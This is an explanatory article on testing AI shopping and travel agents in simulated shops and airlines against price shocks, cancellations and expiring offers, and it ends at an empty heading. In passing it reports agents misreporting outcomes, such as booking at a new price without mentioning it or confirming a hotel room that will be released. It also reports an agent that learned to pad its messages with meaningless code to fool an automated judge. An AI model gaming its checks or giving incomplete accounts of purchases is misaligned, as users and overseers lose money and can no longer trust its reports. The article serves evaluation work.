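# Testing shopping and travel agents against price shocks and disruptions before release

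## What shopping and travel agents do, and why they are tested with invented events

Shopping and travel agents are AI systems that search for goods or trips on a person's behalf, choose among the offers, pay, and later change or cancel what they bought. An *agent* is an AI model that acts through *tools*, which are functions it can call to search flights, read fare conditions, place an order or issue a refund. Before releasing an agent, its developer can run it in a *simulated environment*, which is a copy of a shop, airline or booking service that uses invented data and no real money. The developer can then raise a fare just before payment, cancel a flight, or make the booking system stop responding, and watch what the agent does.

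Shopping and travel agents already spend real money. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, announced that the company's agents could complete purchases with a security check for each one, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. Southern's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (2026) reported that agents working in a browser can update a checkout in shops that run on the e-commerce platform Shopify, and place the order after the buyer confirms it. Mindtrip, a trip-planning service, sells flights inside a chat using live inventory from the booking company Sabre, according to Skift's *Mindtrip Launches Sabre’s Agentic Flight Booking With In-Chat Checkout*. PYMNTS's *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel* (2026) describes a similar link between a corporate travel agency and Anthropic's assistant Claude. Some sellers, including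 United Airlines, refuse traffic from agents.

### One purchase, step by step

On 12 November 2026, four companies announced that an agent had completed the purchase of a real airline ticket, from search to ticketing. FinWave Japan's trade press account, *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), describes the purchase in enough detail to follow it.

A booking begins with a request, which is usually too vague to act on. *Seeking Value*, a Newsweek article (Mills, 2026), gives the example of a trip "within company policy", which leaves open whose policy applies and what it forbids. The agent has to settle such points before it can search. In the November purchase, Booked AI's agent then fetched live offers from a large airline through Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to travel sellers. An offer is a specific flight at a set price, with conditions attached, and it expires.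 The traveller reviewed the flight and fare in the chat and approved both.

Until the agent pays, a mistake wastes only time, such as when a bad search has to be repeated. In the November purchase, the agent paid with a token that stood in for the card number, so it never saw the number itself. Mastercard's system tied the payment to what the traveller had approved. If the two had differed, the payment would have stopped and the agent would have needed a new approval. Travelport and the airline then issued the ticket.

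How hard it is to undo a purchase depends on what the agent bought. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 24 test tasks for agents, includes an invented railway whose Flex tickets are fully refundable but whose Saver tickets are not. An agent that buys a Saver ticket and cancels it must count the lost fare against the traveller's budget. For goods, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that businesses keep control of returns, while buyers keep their card's protection for eligible disputes such as a defective item. That protection may not cover an item that works but that the agent should never have chosen.

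Cancelling can be as hard to reverse as buying, since the seat or room goes back on sale and the old price may be gone. Mills writes that mistakes in handling refunds can also bring a company significant regulatory penalties. A trip usually involves several purchases, and changing one can disrupt the rest. PYMNTS's *Northeast Blizzard Puts Agentic Travel Back in Spotlight*, written as a storm was grounding flights, describes travel as a chain of identity checks, loyalty benefits, company rules and payment authorisations. If the flight moves to the next morning, the first hotel night is wasted and the airport transfer is booked for the wrong time, though the booking systems still list both as valid.

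### Why an ordinary day reveals little

The November purchase was a demonstration. The companies did not name the airline, the flight or the amount, and the account includes no change of fare along the way. The purchase showed that search, approval, payment and ticketing can connect, but it gives very little evidence of what the agent would have done if the fare had gone up after the traveller approved it. Mastercard's check would have blocked the payment, and the agent would then have had to decide whether to ask again at the higher price, look for another flight, or give up and tell the traveller. The agent does not have to make that decision when the price stays the same.

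Andrew Jordan, Travelport's chief technology officer, told Newsweek that unexpected disruptions, including delayed and rerouted flights, are the hardest part of servicing trips with AI. He also thinks customers become far warier when they commit money. These are an executive's judgements, given without failure rates in a video series presented by Cognizant, a Travelport contractor. His counterpart at Cognizant, Nambi Palanivelu, gave the example of an airline cancelling a flight with 200 passengers. Some need another flight, others are owed part of their money back, and the payments may be in different currencies and fall under different countries' rules. Palanivelu said people cannot write out every such combination by hand, so the two companies use Claude to generate more test cases. They are testing Travelport's booking software rather than a customer's agent, but an agent rebooking one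 of those passengers has to deal with the same combinations on the customer's behalf.

Some failures can occur only when something changes. *DynaRev* (2026), a test of web agents whose instructions change in the middle of a task, describes an agent that recognized that a cheaper option had just become eligible but still picked the more expensive one. Another agent responded sensibly to a revised instruction but violated it later in the same task. These cases were chosen to illustrate types of failure, so they don't show how common such failures are. They do suggest that noticing a change and acting on it are separate skills, which a demonstration can't test if nothing changes during it.

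### Why testers do not simply use real websites

Real shops and airlines have real interfaces and price changes, but an agent tested on them could spend real money. *ClawBench*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), goes about as far as a test on live sites can safely go, with 153 everyday tasks on 144 platforms. For each task, a person first completed the steps by hand and identified the one network request that would place the order. During the test, software lets the agent fill in every form, then blocks that request before it reaches the seller. Computing for the best-scoring model cost an average of $7.51 per task, or about $1,150 for all 153. A simulated run also uses paid computing, but it does not need a new safety check each time an airline redesigns its payment page.

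Blocking the last request means that no order ever exists, so the airline has nothing to cancel, and the agent has no ticket to rebook and no refund to get wrong. The test stops just where the expensive part of the purchase begins. Zhang and colleagues also left out tasks that require a real payment with no safe place to intercept it. *CAP* (2026), another set of tasks on live sites, leaves out all real-money transactions, for safety and so that others can repeat the runs.

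Tests on live sites are hard to repeat even when the agent buys nothing. Prices and pages change from day to day, and *CAP* warns that its own scores will drift for this reason. *WebHarbor* (2026) notes that testers also cannot control bot detection or regional restrictions, and that live tests rarely cover tasks behind a login, where people normally change bookings. The cause of a failure can be hard to identify, because a failure on a live site mixes what the agent could not do with what the site did not allow (*Get In, Decide, Prove*, 2026). In *ClawBench*, for example, a run can fail because the site's defences shut the agent out.

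Testing on live websites also means waiting for events to happen. *TimeWarp* (2026), which studies how agents cope as websites change over the years, rejects live testing partly because meaningful changes take so long to arrive and partly because the correct answers change in the meantime. Hurricanes are even harder to test live, because a developer would have to wait for one, and the next version of the agent would face a different storm with different seats left. In a simulated airline, the same hurricane can strike at the same moment in every run. The simulation is less realistic, though, because it contains only the obstacles its builders thought to include.

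### The terms of a test

The examples below use a trip from *AGIBenchmark*. A traveller must get from the fictional town of Harbourton to a conference in Calderford before 13:00, with a two-night hotel stay and no more than 290 in new spending. The fares and events are illustrative.

- A *scenario* is one test case: the starting data, the user's request, any scripted events and the conditions for passing. Example: the timetable, the hotels, the request above, and a rule that the trip must end up booked within 290.
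- A *base run* is a run of the scenario without the scripted event. Example: the agent finds a train for 80 and books it for 80.
- A *disrupted run* is the same scenario with the event, which may be of either kind below. Example: the same request and timetable, but something happens before the agent books.
- A *price shock* is a scripted change in price during the scenario, whether or not anyone tells the agent. Example: the 80 fare becomes 110.
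- A *disruption* is a scripted event that makes part of the plan impossible. Example: the hotel closes after the agent has reserved it.
- An *announced change* reaches the agent as a message. Example: the booking tool replies that the fare is now 110.
- A *silent change* shows only if the agent checks again. Example: the fare is now 110, while the agent is still working from a search result that lists 80.

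Research on disruptions typically uses the same timing as the hotel example. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compares methods for revising itineraries. Each case consists of a request, an itinerary the traveller has already accepted, and a changed environment in which part of that itinerary no longer works.

Testers need to run a scenario both with and without the event to tell whether the event caused a failure. An agent that cannot book a trip in normal conditions will also fail to book it during a storm, and the storm run alone would make it look as if the agent handles storms poorly. Zhu and colleagues tested fifteen models, all open-weight (anyone may download them), and three completed none of the 24 tasks even in the base version, without the event.

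Their experiment also shows how to make the comparison fair. In the base version of the Calderford trip, the agent has the right dates from the start. In the other version, the task first gives a conference date that is one day too late, and the agent's first search or booking returns a notice with the correct date. The final problem is the same in both versions, and an agent that sticks to the old dates fails. The experiment produced 360 pairs of runs across all tasks and models. In 52 pairs the agent succeeded in the base run and failed after the correction, and in 20 it failed in the base run and succeeded after the correction.

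A correction is unlikely to make a task easier, so many of the 20 probably reflect ordinary variation in how a model acts from one run to the next, and some of the 52 must too. Each version ran only once, so it is impossible to tell whether the correction or chance changed the result in any one pair. But chance alone should have produced about as many changes in one direction as in the other, and the net loss was 32 pairs, or roughly 9 in every 100. The agents were told about every change to a task, so this figure does not show whether they notice unannounced ones. In the Calderford task, the notice usually arrives before the agent has booked anything, so the task mainly tests searching again rather than undoing a purchase.

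### Ability, authority and reporting

A developer may run such a scenario to learn whether the agent can find a valid solution (*ability*), whether it stays within what the user allowed (*authority*), or whether it tells the user what actually happened (*reporting*). An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another, and each problem needs a different fix, so a single pass mark doesn't show what to change.

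*AGIBenchmark* scores three things that come close to this division. A goal check G looks at the bookings that exist at the end, a process check P looks for forbidden actions along the way, and an evidence check E compares the agent's report with the facts. Each is 1 or 0, and the joint score is their product, J = G × P × E, so one failure anywhere brings it to zero. To make sure that the checks catch what they should, Zhu and colleagues also wrote deliberately wrong solutions. One always takes the first option on the list and overshoots the budget, which fails G. Another books a first-class seat that arrives on time and fits the budget, although the traveller's rules forbid first class; the trip is fine and only P fails. A third books everything correctly and misstates the total in the message to the traveller, which fails E. (The match with the terms used here is not perfect. *AGIBenchmark*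 counts the budget as part of the goal, whereas a spending limit that a user sets is a matter of authority.)

Payment controls can enforce only some of the limits a user places on an agent's authority. PayBox, a wallet that works with Claude and ChatGPT, lets users restrict it to purchases under $100 or require notice before any purchase, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes plans for spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. These controls work whether or not the agent behaves well, but they are coarse. If a user agreed to a fare of $80 and it rises to $95, the purchase still passes under a $100 cap. A card network also has no access to a traveller's other instructions, such as avoiding first class or keeping the original return ticket.

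For now, a user of ChatGPT Wallet reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, and so has a chance to notice a changed price. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, with limits they set on spending, categories or time periods. The agent itself would then have to avoid bad purchases that those limits allow.

Reporting matters most after something has gone wrong, because the agent's message may be all that the user reads. Suppose an airline cancels an evening flight and the agent finds a seat at seven the next morning, within the budget and the rules. If the agent writes only that the trip is confirmed, the user goes to the airport on the wrong day. The wallet's record would not help, because it stores what the user allowed the agent to buy. In the Calderford task, the agent's itinerary must match the final bookings and dates.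 The spending it reports must be correct to within 0.01, including any fare it lost by cancelling a ticket it had bought too early.

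## How the simulated shop or airline is built, and how a run is checked

A simulated airline starts with a database of flights, fares and bookings. The agent reads and changes it through tools that imitate those of a real booking service. A simulated user makes the request and may answer questions. A clock advances the simulated time, and an event script specifies events such as a storm or a fare rise. After the run, a program called an *end-state check* compares the bookings, orders and payments in the database with those that should exist.

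### Database, tools and user

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) combines most of these parts in a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. The airline has 300 flights between 20 American cities, 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. The agent has thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. It works for the airline rather than the traveller, but a traveller's agent needs much the same simulated environment.

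The airline has written rules, but the program enforces only some of them. If the agent enters a payment method that the customer does not have, the tool returns an error. The agent also has to work out how many bags to charge for, since the number of free bags depends on the customer's membership level and cabin, but here the tool accepts whatever number the agent enters. Leaving some rules unenforced is useful in a test because, if the tools refused every improper request, a careless agent could finish with the same bookings as a careful one.

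A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one scenario, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also include the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." The conversation can go many ways, but the only correct result is that the bottle is returned and nothing else in the database changes.

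The score is r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the expected one exactly, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues note that an agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm breaks the rules but still scores 1. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 35% of the airline scenarios.

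A model playing the customer can answer questions that nobody foresaw, but it may answer them differently the next time. A scripted customer is easier to repeat, but it can't usefully answer a sensible question that the script doesn't cover, so whoever writes the test has to put everything the agent needs into the request or the data.

### Tool replies from a program or from a language model

In *τ-bench*, ordinary program code answers each tool call, while in Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* a language model writes the reply. For example, a developer can declare a flight-search tool with no working code and state in a sentence that flights from Seattle to New York leave at 8am, noon and 6pm and cost between $180 and $420. When the agent searches, the model makes up a list of flights that fits that description.

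Strands Agents presents *ToolSimulator* as an improvement on fixed replies, which return the same text whatever the agent did before. An agent that books a seat should be able to look up the booking afterwards, but a fixed reply cannot reflect the change. *ToolSimulator* keeps a record that several tools share, so a change made with one shows up in another. It also checks that each reply has the required format.

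A program with a database does this too, and it gives the same answer to the same request every time. This consistency matters most for prices. If a description allows any fare from $180 to $420, the end-state check has no exact amount to compare against. If the language model then gives $240 in the search and $265 at booking, the agent faces an unscripted price shock, which the format check misses because both are valid numbers. A program is therefore safer wherever money is involved. A language model is more useful for text that would be tedious to write by hand, such as a hotel clerk's reply to an odd request, or for a quick trial before anyone has built a database.

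### Copied storefronts and bare tools

Some agents shop through a browser. To catch one that clicks the wrong date or misses a fare condition listed below the price, the developer needs a working copy of a website, because a simulator made only of tools has no pages for the agent to read.

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, provides copies of eleven well-known sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and United Airlines. The agent starts logged in and meets no robot checks. Settings in the web address can slow a site down or make it return errors. To check a run, REAL compares the data the site stores in the browser before and after it. Every price, stock level and date is fixed to make runs repeatable, so a developer who wants a fare to rise halfway through a run has to add that change.

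Copying sites by hand takes a lot of work. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates most of it. AI agents browse a real shop and write an anonymous description of its menus, filters, policies and price range. Other agents, which never see the original, build a working shop from the description, with an invented brand and invented products. Programs and a checking agent then test the pages and send faults back for repair. The method costs about $60 per shop. Because the description is readable text, testers can edit it to change the shop without visiting the original again.

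Savadikar and colleagues gave agents matching tasks on real shops and on the copies to see whether the copies behave like the real ones. Success rates were close, and the agents failed in similar ways. These results support using the copies to test searching, filtering and choosing. They are much weaker evidence about price shocks, because the copied shops don't change during a run.

A developer who mainly wants to know how an agent handles a cancelled flight can start with tools alone. The agent then has fewer ways to fail for unrelated reasons, such as missing a button, and agents that buy through a service like Travelport use such tools anyway.

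### The clock

In *τ-bench* the simulated airline does not change while the agent thinks, so nothing can happen between reading a fare and acting on it. *ARE* (2025), a platform from Meta for building simulated environments, instead counts the model's response time on the simulated clock. If the model takes forty seconds to answer and a message is scheduled to arrive after thirty, the agent sees the message before its next step. When the agent chooses to wait, the clock jumps to the next event, so a scenario of several hours can finish in minutes.

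*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) measures simulated time by counting the agent's actions. Its agents run an online clothing shop, so it tests sellers rather than buyers. Almost every tool call uses one operation from a limited allowance, and when the allowance runs out, the simulation advances twelve hours. Slow and fast models therefore get the same test, and a busy server cannot change the result.

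If the simulated clock counts actions rather than time, developers can't tell whether an agent is too slow. After a mass cancellation, a traveller with a slow agent can miss the last seat. A developer could use the action clock to compare decisions, then repeat some scenarios with thinking time included.

### What triggers an event, and how the agent finds out

The simplest trigger is a set time, such as the airport closing at 13:00. But if thinking time counts, a quick agent may have booked its flight by then while a slow one is still searching, so the same closure tests the two agents on different things. *ARE* also has conditional events, which happen only once a condition is met. For example, a script can specify that a taxi ride is cancelled only if the agent has booked one.

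An event can also depend on progress through the task. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a collection of scenarios built on *ARE*, uses such events to test whether agents can adapt to a change. The agent does the first part of the task and reports to the user. A checker then examines that part, and the next event, such as a friend asking to meet at a different time, happens only if the work is correct. Every agent that reaches the event therefore starts from the same position. But an agent that gets the first part wrong never reaches the event, and its run still counts as a failure to adapt, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Developers who use this trigger should count such runs separately.

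The script also determines what the agent learns about an event. Besides announced and silent events, *StoreBench* has rumoured ones, which appear as vague trade news without numbers. Its silent events, such as a collapse in demand, show only in the shop's own sales. An agent that reads a report to look for them uses an operation that could have shipped an order. Rumoured events would also be useful in travel tests. For example, a storm forecast issued before any airline has cancelled flights would show whether an agent gives up a good ticket too early.

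In *ARE*, whoever writes a scenario chooses which events notify the agent. *Gaia2*'s default setting notifies the agent when someone cancels an order or a ride, but not when the shop adds a product or a discount code. In one scenario, the user wants red running shoes as soon as they are available in size 6 for less than $100, so under this setting the agent would have to keep checking the shop. The published list of shop events includes new discount codes but not price increases for existing products, so *Gaia2* is better evidence about disruptions than about price shocks.

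### Seeds and repeatable runs

Simulations often include random details, such as how many seats are left or when customers place orders. The program calculates these details from a number called a *random seed*, so the same seed produces the same details. In *ARE*, the same starting data and seed give the same environment. Raghuvanshi and colleagues use three seeds, and replaying the same actions with the same seed reproduces their shop's records byte for byte.

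They also draw the random numbers for different purposes from separate streams. If everything came from one stream, adding a storm could use up a few numbers and shift all the later ones. The disrupted run would then have different seats and customers from the base run, so the storm would no longer be the only difference between them.

A seed controls only the environment, and the agent may still act differently in the next run.

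### Making sure that a solution exists

Even the best agent will fail a scenario that has no solution, and a good agent can fail one that has two solutions if the check accepts only one. Yao and colleagues looked for both problems by running each of their shop scenarios more than 40 times and inspecting those the agent rarely or never completed. They rewrote the customer's instructions until only one final database was possible. If the customer had no preferred payment method, for example, different runs could end with different charges.

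*ShopGym* checks its tasks against the products, so that no task requires an out-of-stock item or a filter that matches nothing in that section of the shop. For example, a task would not use a blue filter for hats if the shop sold blue clothes but no blue hats. For *Gaia2*, people wrote the solution to each scenario and others checked it independently, while software caught errors such as contradictory times.

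Raghuvanshi and colleagues tested several simple scripted shopkeepers, giving them the same tools and limits as the agents. The best script passed in 97% of cases, compared with 49% for the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An impossible test therefore cannot explain the models' failures.

Showing that no solution exists is harder, because an agent that fails forty times may just be weak. But in a small simulated airline, a program can try every permitted combination of flights, hotels and dates. If none is acceptable, the right result is a *correct refusal*, in which the agent reports that no acceptable plan exists. *Gaia2* includes some impossible requests, such as buying an item that is out of stock, in which the agent should point out the problem. When a scenario includes an event, its author needs to repeat the search on the updated data, because an event such as a storm can remove the only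 solution.

### Checking the result or checking every step

An end-state check is fast and requires no judgement, but it doesn't measure how the agent reached that state. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight, pays $80 to cancel it and then books the right one. The final bookings are correct, so the run passes unless the check also covers payments.

*Gaia2* checks every action that changes something. Each scenario's writer lists the fewest such actions needed to complete it. The agent can search and read without limit, because those actions do not count. The checker first compares the number of times the agent used each tool with the number in the list. It then tries to match each listed action to one the agent took. Details such as a booking number must be identical, while a language model judges whether an email or message has the right content. The order matters only where one action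 depends on another. If an action has a set time, the agent may be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

Froger and colleagues found that this checker agreed with human verdicts on 98% of 450 runs. A language model that received all the criteria and judged the whole run by itself agreed on only 72%. It passed far too many runs, and only about half of those it passed were real successes.

The parts that rely on a language model can still be fooled. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the checker to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its final message with long, meaningless code, and the judging model accepted it. They fixed this by adding a check on message style. *StoreBench* guards its scoring more systematically, using a scripted cheater that tries every trick its developers could find. After repairs, the cheater's average score was 0.04, while the honest scripts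 that did any trading averaged at least 0.46.

Checking every step can also be too strict. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, translated the scenarios into ten languages and had linguists read some of the runs. They found that checking runs by counting actions fails agents that make a harmless mistake, correct it and end in the right state. Mistakes in purchases should be judged by their cost. Cancelling a free hotel reservation a minute after making it does no damage, but cancelling a non-refundable ticket loses the user money. Checking the final bookings and payments tells these two cases apart, and a separate search of the log can find any actions the user had forbidden.

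### Gaia2's categories and scores

*Gaia2* simulates a phone with twelve apps, including a shop and a taxi service. It has no airline, but a cancelled order or taxi ride raises some of the same problems as a cancelled flight. Of its 1,120 scenarios, 800 are original and divided equally among the first five categories below. The other 320 repeat a smaller selection of these under harder conditions, either with tool errors and irrelevant events or with the apps replaced by other agents that the main agent has to instruct.

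The table shows the percentage of scenarios each model completed in a single attempt. Froger and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet in 2025. Caciolai and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, on the English versions of four categories.

| Category | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 69.2 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 79.4 |
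| Search | Combine facts from several apps | 79.6 | 59.8 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Ambiguity | Notice an unclear or impossible request | 51.9 | 24.2 | 25.6 | 58.0 |
| Adaptability | Revise a plan after an event | 40.4 | 38.1 | 39.2 | 63.9 |
| Time | Act at the right moment | 0.0 | 8.1 | – | – |
| Noise | Cope with errors and distractions | 35.4 | 27.7 | – | – |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents | 17.9 | 27.9 | – | – |

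Adaptability is the category closest to a disrupted trip. The best score in 2025 was 42.1%, from a version of Claude 4 Sonnet that reasons before answering. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.9%, a large gain, but still failed more than a third of the scenarios. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different software to run the agents, and GPT-5.4 ran at its default reasoning effort while GPT-5 ran at a high one. Newer models have appeared since, but at the start of June 2026 Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still had no entries from after September 2025.

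Scores are lower for Adaptability than for Execution, but the difference does not measure the effect of events alone, because the two categories contain different tasks and the Adaptability scenarios have no base runs to compare with.

GPT-5 scored zero in the Time category largely because it was too slow. When Froger and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from minimal to low to high, its Execution score rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, but its Time score fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0.0%. They then repeated the Time scenarios without counting thinking time. GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

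Slowness explains only part of the failures, since GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of these scenarios when its thinking took no simulated time. Letting the agent make several tool calls at once did not solve the problem either. At low effort, this made GPT-5 more than three minutes faster on average in the Time scenarios, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%.

Later work points to some progress. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), ordinary agents using three newer models completed between 21.9% and 28.1% of the 32 Time scenarios. The best result, 37.5%, came from a system in which one model assigns parts of the task to helpers, which can stop partway to request new instructions or tools. That system used Gemini 3 Flash. An ordinary agent using the same model scored 25.0%, so the improvement amounts to only four scenarios. The result is clearer for AutoAgents, a system that plans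 its division of work in advance. It completed none of the Adaptability scenarios with any of the three models.

*Async-RBench* (2026) isolates the effect of new information that arrives during the work. A main agent delegates parts of a task to helpers and receives their results either while it is working or in a batch. Nine agents averaged 26.0% in the first case and 29.7% in the second. The gap is small, but all nine scored lower when results arrived while they were working.

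### A hurricane from start to finish

In this invented scenario, it is Wednesday morning, and a traveller in Northfield has to reach Port Ansel, on the coast, by midnight on Thursday. The traveller wants a hotel room there for Thursday and Friday nights, the cheapest route that arrives in time, and a total cost of at most $600 after refunds. The agent may not buy insurance or other extras. If something goes wrong, it may rebook without asking, within the same limits. The journey home is not part of the task.

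The agent can search for flights, trains and coaches, read booking terms, make and cancel bookings, request refunds, and write to the hotel and the traveller. The database has one hotel, at $110 a night. Its terms state that if a guest has not arrived by 22:00 on the first night, and has not told the hotel to expect a later arrival, it releases the room and keeps the full payment. The airline refunds flights that it cancels, but only on request.

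The agent books a direct flight on Thursday at 15:00 for $180 and two nights at the hotel for $220, then reports a total of $400. In the base run, nothing else happens. In the disrupted run, the script waits for both bookings and the report, then moves the clock to 13:00 on Thursday. A hurricane closes Port Ansel's airport until Friday afternoon, but the roads and railway stay open. The airline cancels the traveller's flight, and the agent receives a message saying so. From then on, each tool call takes five simulated minutes.

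Four routes remain. Eastham is an inland airport with a coach to Port Ansel. The totals are correct only if the agent gets the $180 back.

| Route | Fare | Arrival | Total with hotel | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight on Friday evening | $150 | Friday 21:00 | $370 | No, too late |
| Friday flight to Eastham, then coach | $190 | Friday 11:00 | $410 | No, too late |
| Train on Thursday | $400 | Thursday 21:30 | $620 | No, $20 over budget |
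| Thursday flight to Eastham, then coach | $270 | Thursday 23:30 | $490 | Yes |

The only plan that works is for the agent to buy the 19:00 flight to Eastham for $240 and the coach ticket for $30, and request the refund. The total is then $400 + $270 − $180 = $490. Without the refund it would be $670, which is over the limit. Since the coach arrives at 23:30, the agent must also tell the hotel to expect a late guest.

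The simulator runs the clock forward to 08:00 on Friday before it checks anything, because some consequences take hours to appear. Raghuvanshi and colleagues do something similar at the end of their scenarios, when they charge the shop for any orders it should have shipped. The run passes if all of the following are true:

1. The traveller has one ticket for the Thursday flight to Eastham, one for the coach, and no other valid ticket.
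2. The hotel reservation is valid for both nights.
3. Payments minus refunds come to exactly $490.
4. The log shows no purchase of insurance or other extras, even one that the agent later cancelled.
5. The agent's last message gives the new route, the arrival time and the total.

Conditions 1 to 3 make up the end-state check. Condition 4 tests whether the agent stayed within its authority, and condition 5 tests its reporting.

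Now suppose an agent does everything except write to the hotel. At 14:00 it tells the traveller that the new flight leaves for Eastham at 19:00, that the coach reaches Port Ansel at 23:30, and that the room is booked for both nights, for a total of $490. All of this is true when the agent sends it, but the hotel releases the room at 22:00, and the traveller arrives at 23:30 with nowhere to sleep. The run fails condition 2. Anyone who judged it by the agent's message would have passed it, and so would an end-state check that ran at 14:00.

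Changing one price turns the same scenario into a test of correct refusal. If the Thursday flight to Eastham costs $360 instead of $240, the total becomes $610 and no route is acceptable. The agent should then request the refund, buy nothing new, and tell the traveller that the cheapest way to arrive on time is $10 over the limit. An agent that buys the tickets anyway has spent more than the traveller allowed, even though the trip is sensible.

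## Price changes between search and payment

In the hurricane scenario, every fare stays the same between the time the agent reads it and the time the agent pays. Real prices often change in that time. The offer can expire, the item can sell out, or the checkout can add taxes, fees and delivery charges that the first page didn't show.

Price expiry matters most in travel. PhocusWire, a travel trade publication, contrasts flights with shirts, whose prices rarely change in the three minutes it takes to buy one. Shops usually give an agent more time. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard for purchases through agents. Under its *Checkout Capability*, a checkout session lasts six hours unless the seller sets another limit, although an item can still sell out during that time. The total an agent reads before opening a checkout may also be only an estimate, as in the carts Shopify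 offers to agents.

Taxes and fees can raise the price even when the seller changes nothing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* examined 330 online merchants with software that identified itself as automated, and could work out the full cost at only 18. Some of the other sites blocked the software, so the remaining 312 merchants were not necessarily hiding fees. One resort listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but gave no information about tax, so an agent with a fixed budget could not tell from that page whether the room was affordable. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to show a total price. The total may leave out government charges and shipping if the seller discloses them before the buyer agrees to pay.

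A developer can simulate a price increase between search and payment without changing any price in the database. For example, the search tool can return $389 while the booking tool adds a $30 tax and quotes $419. Searching again will still return $389, so the agent has to read the final total before paying.

### Validity windows and holds

A *validity window* is the time during which the buyer can book at the offered price. Once it closes, the seller's system should reject the old offer. The agent then has to search again, and the new price may be higher or lower.

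A *hold* keeps a seat, room or item for the buyer for a limited time. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) lists several that travel companies already use. An airline reservation has a ticketing time limit, after which the system releases the seat, and a hotel can keep a room until an agreed option date. Shops can also reserve stock during checkout. In the payment company Adyen's system for agent purchases, cancelling a checkout session releases the stock it had reserved.

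Holds are especially useful to an agent that needs its user's approval, because without a hold the fare may change again before the user answers. But a hold on a seat does not always fix the fare, so a scenario should specify whether the hold covers the seat, the fare, or both.

### The UCP Playground experiment

*We Tested 5 AI Models on Expiring Travel Inventory* (Benji Fisher, April 2026) is the most direct test of expiring offers. Fisher runs UCP Checker, a service that checks whether sellers' systems work with agents, and its test environment, UCP Playground. At the time, UCP had no standard way for a seller to state that a fare was valid for only 15 minutes. Fisher's team built a simulated travel seller that could do this, with six flights, five hotels and nine tools.

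Flight offers lasted 30 seconds and hotel offers lasted 10 seconds. If an agent tried to book an expired offer, the server rejected the booking and returned a message to search again. Each new search moved prices at random by up to 15% in either direction. The agent could place a hold, which kept an offer valid for another five minutes.

In the first test, Fisher told five models to book the cheapest nonstop flight from San Francisco to New York without asking for confirmation. All five did so, in 12 to 39 seconds. Four of the models then went through the harder tests:

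- **Mixed expiry.** The agent had to book a flight and a hotel together. The hotel offer often expired while the model was still thinking, but the flight offer remained valid. Three models searched for hotels again and booked both. GPT-5.2 kept trying to hold offers that had already expired, and ran out of turns.
- **A 35-second wait.** The agent searched, and all its offers expired before the user told it to go ahead and book the cheapest ones it had found. Claude Opus 4.6 searched again before trying to book. The other three tried the old offers first, then searched again. All four completed the booking, and none mentioned the new price.
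- **Questions about expiry.** Fisher told the models to look at the validity window and asked what it meant. All four explained correctly how long the offers lasted and what happened afterwards, and they suggested a hold.
- **An instruction to report changes.** Fisher repeated the 35-second wait, but told the agent to give the old and new prices before proceeding if the price had changed. Three models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched again and listed the new results without comparing them with the old ones.

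A final test, run locally with all five models, cut both windows to three seconds.

| Model | Mixed expiry | 35-second wait | Told to report changes | Three-second offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Booked both | Booked, new price not mentioned | Reported $424.55 → $392.42 | Failed |
| GPT-5.2 | Ran out of turns | Booked, new price not mentioned | Reported $437.47 → $378.19 | Booked |
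| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Booked both | Booked, new price not mentioned | Did not report | Failed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Booked both | Booked, new price not mentioned | Reported $380.36 → $396.08 | Failed |
| Grok 4 | – | – | – | Failed |

The three-second test mostly measures speed. GPT-5.2 succeeded because it searched and booked in the same batch of tool calls. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and Gemini understood the error and searched three or four times, but were too slow every time. Grok 4 searched once and never tried to book. Fisher concludes that a window shorter than about five to ten seconds excludes agents, and recommends a minimum of 60 seconds, or 15 to 30 minutes for travel.

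With the 35-second wait, the server announced that the offer had expired but not that the price had changed. The new fare simply appeared in the new results. The old fare was still in the conversation, so the models had both numbers, but they did not compare them for the user. When Fisher asked for the comparison, three of the four could make it. The models therefore failed mainly at reporting the change, and a test that checked only for a valid booking would have passed all four.

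Fisher slightly overstates the case in concluding that agents deal with expiry only after an error. Claude Opus searched again before the server had rejected anything, and Fisher notes that GPT-5.2 placed holds without being told to.

### How much weight the results can bear

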